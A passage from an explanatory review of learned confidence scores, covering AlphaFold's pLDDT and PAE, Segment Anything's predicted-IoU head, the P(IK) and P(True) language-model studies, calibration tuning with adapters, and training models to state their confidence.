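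The test also leaves out residues that experiments could not locate, because they have no true position to compare with. These made up about 15% of residues in one set of PDB sequences that Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues examined. Many of them belong to disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. AlphaFold 2 usually gives such regions a low pLDDT, and on a benchmark of 178,124 residues pLDDT identified disorder with an AUROC of 0.897. A separate AlphaFold 2 head, trained to predict which residues experiments can locate, reached 0.921. A low pLDDT can therefore mean either that AlphaFold failed to find the structure or that the region has no single structure. DeepMind advises against interpreting regions with a pLDDT below 50 except as a possible sign of disorder.

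Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3's confidence scores on 8,856 complexes released between May 2022 and January 2023, after the model's training cutoff of September 2021. Accuracy rose with confidence for proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules. In one complex, the predicted aligned error (PAE) was low between two pairs of chains whose contacts AlphaFold 3 had predicted well, and highest between two pairs whose predicted contacts were completely wrong. This test set also included proteins similar to those in the training data.

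### When high confidence is misleading

AlphaFold 2 often gets some details wrong even in its highest confidence band. For residues with a pLDDT above 90, it pointed about 80% of side chains, the parts that stick out from the protein's backbone, in the right direction at their first bond. Errors in the other 20% could matter to someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein, even if the backbone is almost perfect. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues consider only the backbone generally correct at the lower threshold of 70.

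Crystallographers have found the predictions accurate enough to help solve new structures. An X-ray experiment records only part of the information needed to calculate a structure, and researchers can often recover the rest by starting from a similar structure. *AlphaFold two years on*, a 2024 review, reports that AlphaFold predictions worked as starting structures in cases where every one from the PDB had failed. The two main crystallography software packages now convert pLDDT into a standard measure of uncertainty about atom positions. The predictions still need checking, and *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) concludes that they speed up experiments but do not replace them.

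Confident predictions are hardest to check for proteins without an experimental structure. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues predicted the structure of glucose-6-phosphatase, a membrane enzyme involved in controlling blood sugar, with a median pLDDT of 95.5. They knew of no experimental structure for it. Membrane proteins are difficult to study and therefore scarce in the PDB, which leaves fewer examples for training and testing the head. *Fold or flop*, a 2026 assessment of AlphaFold predictions for whole proteomes (all the proteins of an organism), warns that pLDDT reflects only local accuracy. The public database now has more than 200 million predictions, so most users have only the model's own scores to judge them by.

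AlphaFold 2 is also less accurate when it has few related sequences, especially fewer than about 30, and when a protein's shape depends on contact with other proteins. The head can sometimes detect the second problem. In one such protein, AlphaFold 2 predicted the compact domain well but mispredicted most of a long section that touches another protein, and the head gave the incorrect part a low pLDDT.

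Proteins with more than one shape are harder for the heads, because each label comes from a comparison with one experimental structure. Cereblon, a human protein, is open on its own and closes when certain drugs bind to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape both with and without a drug, and all ten predictions of the unbound protein were closed, so comparing them would not have revealed the mistake. A high pLDDT would not rule out this mistake, because the movement mainly changes the position of one domain relative to another. A user could be alerted by a high PAE between the domains, but only if the head had learned that their positions vary.

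A single reference structure can also make a reasonable prediction look wrong. Among the predictions for the 151 long chains, the one whose pTM most overstated its accuracy appears to be a plausible alternative shape of the protein, so its low TM-score may reflect the choice of reference more than the quality of the prediction.

### Choosing among predicted structures

AlphaFold also uses its confidence scores to choose which structure to output. AlphaFold 2 runs five trained models and keeps the prediction with the highest confidence score. AlphaFold 3 normally chooses from 25 structures, five samples from each of five random seeds.

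The clearest evidence that choosing predictions by confidence helps came from antibodies bound to their targets, where the top-ranked predictions kept improving as the number of seeds rose to 1,000. If confidence had ranked the structures at random, generating more of them would not have improved the one chosen. The heads can therefore tell better from worse predictions of the same complex, which is harder than telling easy proteins from difficult ones. Abramson and colleagues did not see such a large gain for other types of molecule.

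Confidence alone did not reliably exclude chemically impossible structures. AlphaFold 3 sometimes builds the mirror image of a molecule or puts two atoms in the same place. On a benchmark of 428 proteins with bound molecules, Abramson and colleagues divided the ranking score by 100 whenever a molecule had either fault. Even so, 4.4% of the results had a mirror-image error. A simple geometric check can find these errors without a trained head.

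AlphaFold 3 can also produce false but orderly-looking structure in disordered regions, where AlphaFold 2 usually produces a loose ribbon that is easy to recognize as unreliable. The confidence head typically gives these regions very low confidence, which warns users of errors they could no longer spot from the structure alone. Abramson and colleagues reduced the problem by adding AlphaFold 2-style predictions to the training data.

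### Segment Anything's mask-quality head

SAM takes an image and a prompt, such as a click or a box. A click on a shirt could refer to the shirt or to the person wearing it, so SAM can return several masks and needs a way to rank them.

Most earlier systems for outlining individual objects used the confidence in the object's class as a score for the mask, according to *A Survey on Instance Segmentation* (2020). A network can be certain that it has found a dog, however, and still leave out the dog's legs. A system called Mask Scoring R-CNN addressed this with a head that takes the object's features and the predicted mask and estimates how well the mask matches the true one. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the total area they cover:

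IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B| − |A ∩ B|).

If a predicted mask has 100 pixels, the true one has 120 and they share 90, the IoU is 90/130, or 0.69.

SAM's head estimates the intersection over union (IoU) between each predicted mask and the true mask. The true mask is known during training, so the program can calculate the actual IoU and train the head on the squared difference between that value and its estimate. This head trains together with the rest of the model, whereas *Mask-guided sample selection for Semi-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2020) trains a similar head after freezing the rest of the network, which makes it a probe.

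The quality of these labels depends on the masks treated as ground truth. According to *Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (2024), SAM was trained in three stages. People drew 4.3 million masks for the first, people and the model together produced 5.9 million for the second, and the model alone produced 1.1 billion for the third, about 99% of the total. If earlier versions of the model regularly left out the same part of an object, a new mask with the same mistake could have a high IoU, and the head would learn to score it highly. AlphaFold 2's confidence head is better protected against this because its labels come from experiments.

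*Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* also used the head to decide which masks to keep when finding all the objects in an image. A minimum predicted IoU of 0.9 worked better than 0.95 or 0.99 on every dataset, probably because the stricter limits removed too many good masks.

*SAMRefiner* (2025), which uses SAM to improve rough masks, tested the ranking more directly. On the DAVIS-585 dataset, choosing the mask with the highest predicted IoU gave worse results than choosing the one with the highest true IoU, so SAM had produced better masks than the ones its head selected. *SAMRefiner* attributes this to the head not being trained for the particular objects that users want to outline.

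To fix this, the method adapts the head using the rough masks. For each image, it finds the SAM mask that overlaps most with the rough one, then trains the head to score that mask highest, using a ranking loss like Yoo and Kweon's. SAM's masks are often better than the rough one, so this can select the wrong mask, but training on many images may average out some of these errors. Training changes only a small set of weights added to the head, so SAM still produces the same masks.

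Medical scans could cause larger ranking errors, since the borders between tissues can be much fainter than the edges of objects in photographs. A hospital could check for this by having a specialist outline structures in some scans, then comparing the masks that SAM's head scores highest with the candidate masks that best match the outlines.

### Errors that the heads can and cannot detect

The table compares the errors that each score is suited to detecting.

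| Score | Given for | Can detect | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| pLDDT | each residue (AlphaFold 2) or atom (AlphaFold 3) | badly predicted local shape | domains in the wrong relative position |
| PAE | each pair of residues | domains in the wrong relative position | another shape that the protein can take |
| SAM's predicted IoU | each mask | a mask that covers much too much or too little | a small but important missing part |

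AlphaFold's scores are more useful than SAM's for locating errors. A biologist can ignore a loop with a low pLDDT and use the rest of the protein, but SAM gives one number for the whole mask. That number can be high even when the mask has a serious fault. If an object covers 10,000 pixels and the mask misses only a 200-pixel tip, the IoU is 0.98. That mask would be good for cutting a person out of a photograph, but poor for outlining a tumour if the missing tip were the part nearest a blood vessel.

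SAM's score also contains less information about uncertainty than AlphaFold's output. Like ConfidNet's head, SAM's head trains on squared error and so learns to predict an average. A predicted IoU of 0.8 could mean that the mask almost certainly has slightly rough edges, or that it has an 80% chance of being perfect and a 20% chance of outlining the wrong object. AlphaFold's probabilities over 50 bins can distinguish such cases. For example, the probabilities of the bins above 70 add up to the estimated chance that a residue's lDDT is above 70.

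The reference masks also limit what SAM's head can learn. *Segment Anything* (2023) notes that reference masks can have systematic errors at the edges, and that some include the hidden part of a partly covered object while others leave it out. Its evaluation therefore also used human ratings from 1 to 10, based on whether each mask showed a real object, had a clean edge and matched the prompt. SAM's head is trained on IoU, so it learns to predict how well a mask agrees with the one in the dataset. A head trained on human ratings could learn to accept several valid masks for the same click.

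## P(IK): a language model predicting whether it knows the answer

AlphaFold and Segment Anything score an output after producing it. For a language model, a score is more useful before the model writes anything, because a system could then send a question the model would probably get wrong to a search engine or a stronger model instead. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) trained a head to estimate, from the question alone, how likely the model is to answer correctly. They called this probability P(IK), where IK stands for "I know".

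### Training on 30 answers per question

The main experiment used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions with short answers.

1. Show the language model ten solved examples and a new question, and sample 30 answers. Each token is drawn at random with the probability that the model gives it, so the answers can differ.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong by comparing its text with the accepted answers.
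3. Turn each mark into a training example. If 20 answers are right and 10 are wrong, the question appears 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with the label "don't know".
4. Attach a head that gives a score at the last token of the question, and fine-tune the head and the whole language model on these labels.

The loss is cross-entropy. For a question with 20 right answers out of 30 and a score of p, the average loss is

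L(p) = −(20/30) ln p − (10/30) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 2/3. The repeated labels therefore teach the head the share of right answers, and a question that the model gets right two thirds of the time has a different target from one it always gets right. The head also had plenty of errors to learn from, unlike ConfidNet's, because Kadavath and colleagues had not first trained the language model to answer these questions.

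Fine-tuning changes the whole model, so the head is not a probe, and its AUROC is only weak evidence about what the original model had already computed.

A high P(IK) also doesn't always indicate knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of asking for a composite number (one with smaller factors) between 1 and 100. About three quarters of these numbers are composite, so a model that guessed at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75.

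They also tried having the model write out its confidence as a percentage, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they kept the head.

### P(True): judging an answer already given

In separate experiments, Kadavath and colleagues studied a method that needs no extra head or training. The model first answers a question. It then receives a new prompt with the question and the proposed answer, and must label the answer (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gives to (A).

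Unlike P(IK), P(True) can separate right from wrong answers to the same question. In the example above, all 30 answers have the same P(IK), about 0.67, while a good P(True) would be high for the 20 right answers and low for the other 10. But the model has to write an answer first, which can take a lot of compute for a long program or proof.

Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was badly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding 20 examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, especially on tasks with short answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than the average answer, and this difference grew with model size.

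A simpler signal is how much the sampled answers vary, since a model that is guessing might give a different answer each time. This signal worked to some extent on trivia, but on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it became less reliable as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked.

### Transfer from trivia to other tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tested the head trained on trivia on four other kinds of task. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the missing last word of a passage, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. The arithmetic questions range from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, and the Python tasks require a function that passes a set of tests. The table gives AUROC and Brier scores for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right.

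| Task | AUROC, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |

The trivia head was better at ranking arithmetic questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly than at ranking trivia questions. This may be because the size of the numbers and the operation show how hard an arithmetic question is, as with "4 plus 9" and "423 times 740". A high AUROC on a set that mixes such easy and hard questions doesn't show that the head could predict which of two similar multiplications the model would get wrong.

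The right-hand columns show results for a head trained on every task except GSM8K, so only its GSM8K result tests transfer. The rise there from 0.624 to 0.752 suggests that varied training helps on a new task. The large gains on LAMBADA and Python show that the trivia head missed much of what a head could learn about those tasks.

Arithmetic also shows how a head can rank questions well while being poorly calibrated. Suppose the model can answer 80 of 100 questions, and the head gives those 80 a score of 0.4 and the other 20 a score of 0.2. The ranking is perfect, so AUROC is 1. But the Brier score is 0.8 × 0.6² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.296, which is worse than the 0.16 for a head that always gives 0.8. Training on trivia teaches the head both which features go with right answers and how high to set the score. On a new task, the same features may still go with right answers while the scores are all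 too low.

The trivia-trained heads were mostly underconfident on new tasks. LAMBADA was the extreme case. The heads gave nearly every question a low score, and their Brier score was far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always giving 0.5. Recalibrating the scores would not have been enough, because the heads also ranked the questions poorly. On GSM8K, training on more tasks changed the error from underconfidence to overconfidence. Brier scores are less informative on this task, because the model got most of the problems wrong and a head could do well by giving low scores throughout.

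In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a similar fault in a model's own answers. They asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, although only half of the conclusions were valid. The difference between its raw scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without changing the ranking.

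When the head was trained only on trivia, its AUROC on LAMBADA, arithmetic and Python generally rose with model size across four models from 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. Calibration on trivia also improved. But each head predicts whether its own model will answer correctly, so the labels differed between models, and the trend may partly reflect changes in which questions the models could answer.

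### Adding articles and hints

P(IK) also responded to information that its training questions never included. The 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(IK) of 18% to a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. When Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, the score rose to 78%.

Adding the relevant Wikipedia articles also raised the average score across TriviaQA. Short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short text. The test compared relevant articles only against having no article, so any text on the same subject might also raise the score.

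The tests with hints had better controls. Kadavath and colleagues added three kinds of hint to GSM8K problems, which neither head had seen in training:

- Correct solutions, cut off at various points, generally raised P(IK) more when they revealed more of the working.
- Wrong solutions to the same problem gave lower scores than correct ones, though they still partly misled the head.
- Solutions to other problems lowered the score.

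The best evidence that P(IK) reflects whether the added text is useful is that it differs between correct and wrong solutions given as hints. A head that responded only to whether the hint matched the subject of the question would treat both alike. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model wrote all the wrong solutions while the correct ones appear to come from the dataset, so a difference in style could explain part of the gap. The head trained on four tasks responded more consistently to partial hints than the one trained only on trivia.

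### Knowledge of the model or difficulty of the question?

A head could predict errors well by learning which questions are hard for every model. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same design but different training data. One trained on four copies of a high-quality dataset, and the other on one copy mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained a P(IK) head for each model and compared the heads' scores on questions that only one model answered correctly.

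| | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Average P(IK) from A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Average P(IK) from B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each head gave higher scores to the questions its own model got right, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. The heads had therefore learned something specific to their models, because heads that measured only a shared difficulty would both have given higher scores to the same group of questions. But the effect is small, and the scores for the two groups overlapped heavily.

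This result also doesn't show that a head needs access to its own model. Suppose model A is better at opera questions and model B at football questions. A head trained on A's graded answers could learn to score opera questions higher from their wording alone. An unrelated model trained on the same grades could learn to do the same.

Kadavath and colleagues next tested this by fine-tuning A to predict whether B would answer correctly, as well as whether A itself would, and fine-tuning B to do the same.

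| Model that was fine-tuned | Predicting A's answers (AUROC / Brier) | Predicting B's answers (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 / 0.149 | 0.846 / 0.158 |
| B | 0.863 / 0.150 | 0.872 / 0.144 |

B predicted whether its own answers were correct better than A did, by 0.026 AUROC, but the two did equally well on A's answers. One explanation is that B is a slightly better predictor in general and each model also has an advantage on its own answers. If each effect were 0.013, they would cancel for A's answers and add up to 0.026 for B's. Another explanation is that only B has an advantage on its own answers. Kadavath and colleagues gave no measure of variation between runs, so chance could also explain part of the difference.

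The two models were also very similar and got many of the same questions right, so either could easily stand in for the other. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) later compared less closely related models and found that a model had a small advantage in predicting its own correctness on factual questions but none in mathematics.

### Question-only prediction in newer models

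Kadavath and colleagues used Anthropic's private models and did not release their code. The closest replication on open models is *No Answer Needed* (Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025), which tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It left the models unchanged and used a simple probe. The probe averages a model's hidden states at the end of questions the model answers correctly, does the same for questions it answers incorrectly, and scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies in the direction from the second average to the first.

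For comparison, they trained an outside predictor on the same grades, giving it a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. They trained both predictors only on TriviaQA. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe on the model's hidden states | Outside predictor |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.734–0.826 | 0.759–0.852 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.680–0.825 | 0.583–0.723 |
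| Countries of cities | 0.732–0.880 | 0.663–0.710 |
| Arithmetic | 0.782–0.858 | 0.337–0.528 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.586–0.770 | 0.568–0.638 |
| GSM8K | 0.499–0.601 | 0.558–0.598 |

The outside predictor did better on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe transferred much better to other factual questions and to arithmetic. This suggests that the hidden states contain a more general sign of success than the question's wording does. The result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the outside predictor used a text summary rather than the hidden states of another model that could answer the questions.

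As in 2022, a head trained on trivia transferred well to arithmetic and poorly to GSM8K. Training directly on mathematics works better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on mathematics problems and measured AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.85, depending on the model and on how they sampled its answers. Using the probes to choose which of several models should answer each problem matched the best single model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark at about 70% lower cost.

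Longer reasoning made success harder to predict with a linear probe. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning setting from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear network reached 0.76 at the high setting, so the hidden states still held information that the linear probe missed.

They also distinguished difficulty for people from difficulty for the model, using competition problems rated by how well students had done on them. Difficulty for students was easier to read from the hidden states. At the high reasoning setting, the probe's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 with it, but only 0.40 with the model's own success rate. Even so, probes trained on the model's results predicted its failures better than the student-based ratings did.

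P(IK) now often refers to a probe. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026), for example, uses the name for a small network that reads the last prompt token of a frozen visual question-answering model. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) is closer to the original method and fine-tunes a whole language model to predict, from the question alone, whether a target model will answer correctly.

Other researchers ask the model to state its chance of success, without using a head. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) did this on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except among Anthropic's Claude models, so the improvement with size that Kadavath and colleagues found may not extend to stated estimates. *Blind Spots*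 (2026) tested models on command-line tasks. On one benchmark, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

Long tasks are harder to judge in advance. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) extended P(IK) to P(IS), the probability that "I succeed", and tested it on 100 software repairs. Each model could read the code first but could not run or change it. The AUROC was 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, although it completed only 22% of the tasks. Estimates made after seeing the finished repair, which resemble P(True), ranked the tasks slightly worse for all three models. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences was statistically significant.

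Any question-only score can also become outdated when developers update the model. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether they could answer each question and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They then trained the models on new facts. Accuracy rose for all seven, but the AUROC of the scores fell for six. For Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. Training the updated model to judge which questions it could now answer raised its AUROC to 0.790 and kept nearly all of the accuracy gain.

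The problem is worse during reinforcement learning, when the model changes continually. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) avoid retraining the predictor by giving it a list of questions that the model has recently answered, each marked right or wrong. The predictor uses this list to estimate the model's chance of answering a new question correctly, without reading the model's hidden states. Early in the training of three models, the predictor's AUROC was 0.88 to 0.89, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for a conventional predictor that has to be retrained as the model changes. Over all of training, the difference was smaller, between 0.006 and 0.073.

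## Calibration tuning: learning from a thousand graded answers

P(IK) required fine-tuning every weight of a large private model. Calibration tuning takes less compute, works on open models, and scores an answer after the model has written it. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that about a thousand graded answers were enough for calibration tuning to beat methods that need no training.

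Those untrained methods did poorly on open-ended questions. Kapoor and colleagues removed the answer options from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, so that the model had to write its own answer. The probability of the answer's text was then of little use for judging whether it was right, partly because one answer can be worded in many ways. Asking the model for its confidence ranked answers better but gave badly calibrated numbers. Comparing ten sampled answers gave good calibration but weak ranking, and took about ten times the compute.

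### A probe, adapters and a question in words

Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways to use graded answers. In each, the model reads the question and a proposed answer, and the output is the probability that the answer is right.

- **Probe:** a small neural network reads the last-layer features of the frozen model.
- **LoRA:** the same small network reads the features, but training also changes them through small adapters.
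- **LoRA with a prompt:** the text asks whether the answer is correct and offers "i" for no and "ii" for yes. Training adjusts the adapters so that the model's probability for "ii" predicts the grade.

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Each layer of a language model multiplies its input by large matrices of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in such a matrix W, while LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

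W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A.

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, the setting Kapoor and colleagues used, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as W. Switching the adapters off restores the original model, which still writes the answers. Judging each answer requires a second pass through the network.

The training set had about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 datasets, covering science, common sense and reading comprehension but not MMLU. The six models were LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and the chat version of each. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers. In a check on five subjects, its estimates of a model's accuracy differed from human graders' by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 16.8 for simple text matching. Some labels were therefore wrong in both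 training and testing.

### The penalty for drifting from the original model

Adapters can fit the training grades too closely and distort what the model has already learned. Kapoor and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the difference between the original model's next-token probabilities, p, and the tuned model's, q. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

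JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_k ln(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ q_k ln(q_k / m_k).

The sums run over all possible tokens. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the original model gives the first a probability of 0.9. If the tuned model gives it 0.5, the penalty is about 0.10. The penalty is zero when the models agree and cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. It applies only to the answer's text, so the tuned model can still freely change its verdict on the answer.

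Averaged over the six models, calibration error was 29.9% without the penalty and 10.8% with it. AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716. The penalty therefore mostly brought the predicted probabilities closer to the models' actual accuracy, and did little to improve how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Why a thousand labels go a long way

Kapoor and colleagues trained models on sets of 200 to 20,000 graded answers. With about 1,000, the tuned models beat the simpler methods and did nearly as well as those trained on 20,000. More labels kept helping, but the gains were small after about 5,000. A specialist grading one answer a minute would need about 17 hours to grade the first thousand.

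A thousand graded answers can be enough, probably because the language model has already learned most of what it needs. Its original training covered the subjects in the questions and included many examples of people calling statements right or wrong. It only has to learn from the grades how to apply this knowledge to its own answers.

Errors are also much more common here than in ConfidNet's training data. If a model gets a third of its answers wrong, 1,000 graded answers include over 300 errors. Wrong grades may also explain some of the levelling off, since extra labels from the same grader repeat its systematic mistakes.

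### Transfer to new subjects and kinds of question

The tuning data contained almost no social science, yet the tuned models did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on its other subjects. This is a fairly mild test, because the base models' pretraining data included plenty of social science.

Changing the question format was harder. The probe beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended ones required adapters. A probe trained on multiple-choice answers also transferred poorly to open-ended ones. The model with adapters and a prompt, trained only on multiple-choice answers, did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended answers.

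The difference may arise because last-layer features mainly serve to predict the next token. After a multiple-choice answer, they may still reflect how close the choice between the options was, but after a written answer, the next token might be a full stop, which has little to do with whether the answer was right. The prompt makes the verdict the next token, and the adapters let earlier layers help compute it.

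A bigger head on the same features would probably not have closed the gap. In tests on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that replacing a linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC by only 0.037 on average. Kapoor and colleagues used only the last layer, so a probe on a different layer might have done better.

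They also tested questions with no known answer, which should ideally get low scores. The tuned model scored them lower than the untrained prompt did, and it stayed well calibrated on answerable questions from the same dataset. The lower scores may partly reflect the wording, since unanswerable questions are often speculative or philosophical.

The hardest test was a set of 62 easy programming problems, because the training data contained no code. In the table, "untrained" means asking the model the same kind of true-or-false question without tuning it.

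| Model | Problems solved | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, tuned | Calibration error, untrained | Calibration error, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 70.2% | 21.4% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 21.0% | 0.471 | 0.702 | 52.7% | 56.1% |

Ranking improved for all three models, but calibration became slightly worse for two of them. LLaMA solved only two problems, so its AUROC depends almost entirely on where those two fell in the ranking. Its calibration error is easier to interpret, because a head that gave every program a 3% chance of working would have had an error close to zero.

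### Swapping the answers

A tuned model could predict errors by checking each answer or by learning which questions the base model tends to get wrong. To distinguish the two, Kapoor and colleagues replaced every answer in the training data with a wrong one but kept the original grades.

Suppose the model had correctly answered "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia. The new training example might pair the question with "Sydney" and still carry the label "right". If the model had got a chemistry question wrong, the example would contain a wrong answer labelled "wrong". Every answer is now wrong whatever its label, so reading the answers no longer helps predict the labels. The model can still learn from the questions, for instance that chemistry questions are often labelled "wrong", so it learns something close to P(IK).

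The model trained on swapped answers did about as well as the probe, but much worse than the same method trained on the real answers. The first result shows that the shortcut of using only the question can produce predictions as good as the probe's. It does not prove that the probe ignored the answers, because two predictors can reach the same score using different information.

The second result shows that the full method also learned from the answers. It may have learned to check them against facts or to use simpler signs, such as an answer's length or hesitant wording. The gap may overstate how much the answers contributed, since a model trained only on wrong answers could respond oddly to right ones. Removing the answers from the training data would be a cleaner test.

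### Predictions without the model's own features

Kapoor and colleagues also trained a classifier on sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning) from two general-purpose models, SBERT and one of OpenAI's. The classifier did about as well as the probe on answers from LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, so the probe's results are not evidence that a model's own features reveal more about its errors than another model's embeddings do.

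After tuning, Mistral 7B also predicted LLaMA-2 7B's errors better than LLaMA did. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that what these methods learn is probably not specific to one model. But Mistral is the stronger model and may answer more of the questions correctly, which would help it spot LLaMA's errors. LLaMA could still have a small advantage in predicting its own errors that Mistral's higher accuracy outweighs.

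### Later tests of probes and adapters

A later comparison found a smaller gap between probes and adapters. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained both to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.867, and a head with adapters had 0.905. On mathematics problems, which neither was trained on, they scored 0.864 and 0.875. The probe took its input from a layer slightly before the last and was trained on labels for individual tokens, and either choice may have improved its scores.

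Linear probes trained on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. The gap was under 0.05 when probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones. As with multiple-choice and open-ended questions, training on the harder format transferred better.

Obeso and colleagues also wanted the adapted model to write the answers, so it could flag errors as it wrote. This avoids a second pass but makes the penalty more important, because any drift now changes what users read. With a strong penalty on Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.854 for the linear probe. The model kept its MMLU accuracy, and an AI judge preferred its answers to the original's 52.8% of the time.

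*HARISSA* (2026), a system for running models on local devices, combines the two approaches. It trains adapters and a correctness head on the frozen model's graded answers, then discards the head and fits linear probes to the adapted model's answers. The probes therefore learn from the errors of the model that users will run.

### Training a model to state its confidence

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether people act on these scores. In their study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B Instruct. Participants accepted the model's answers more often when a tuned score was high, and largely ignored random scores. The tuned scores helped the weakest participants most and had less effect on average accuracy.

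Much of the later work trains the model to write its confidence next to its answer, which also works when users cannot see the model's internal features. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They sampled several answers to each question and measured how often the most common one appeared. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure.

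On school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its calibration error fell from 75% to 4%. The gains were smaller in subjects it had not trained on. AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75 on medical questions and from 0.67 to 0.73 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but calibration error on TruthfulQA rose from 10% to 18%. Training a model to rate single answers did not reliably help it choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right.

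Steyvers and colleagues then left out the grades and trained the model to state the raw level of agreement. Ranking hardly changed, but calibration error was 27 points higher. In this method, the model could learn to rank its answers without grades, and the grades served to match its stated confidence to its accuracy.

Other methods teach a model to add "I don't know" to its answers. R-Tuning sorts training questions into known and unknown. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead samples five answers to each question and trains the model to add the phrase only where all five were wrong. Training also gives more weight to questions the model often gets right. On HaluEval, a set of general questions, its model added a needless "I don't know" to 11.4% of right answers, compared with 50.2% for R-Tuning. Part of this improvement comes from using the phrase less often. The published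 figures imply that the new method added it to about 56% of wrong answers, and R-Tuning to about 90%.

### Rewards for calibration

Reasoning models usually learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q as well, and subtract the squared error of that confidence:

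R = z − (q − z)²,

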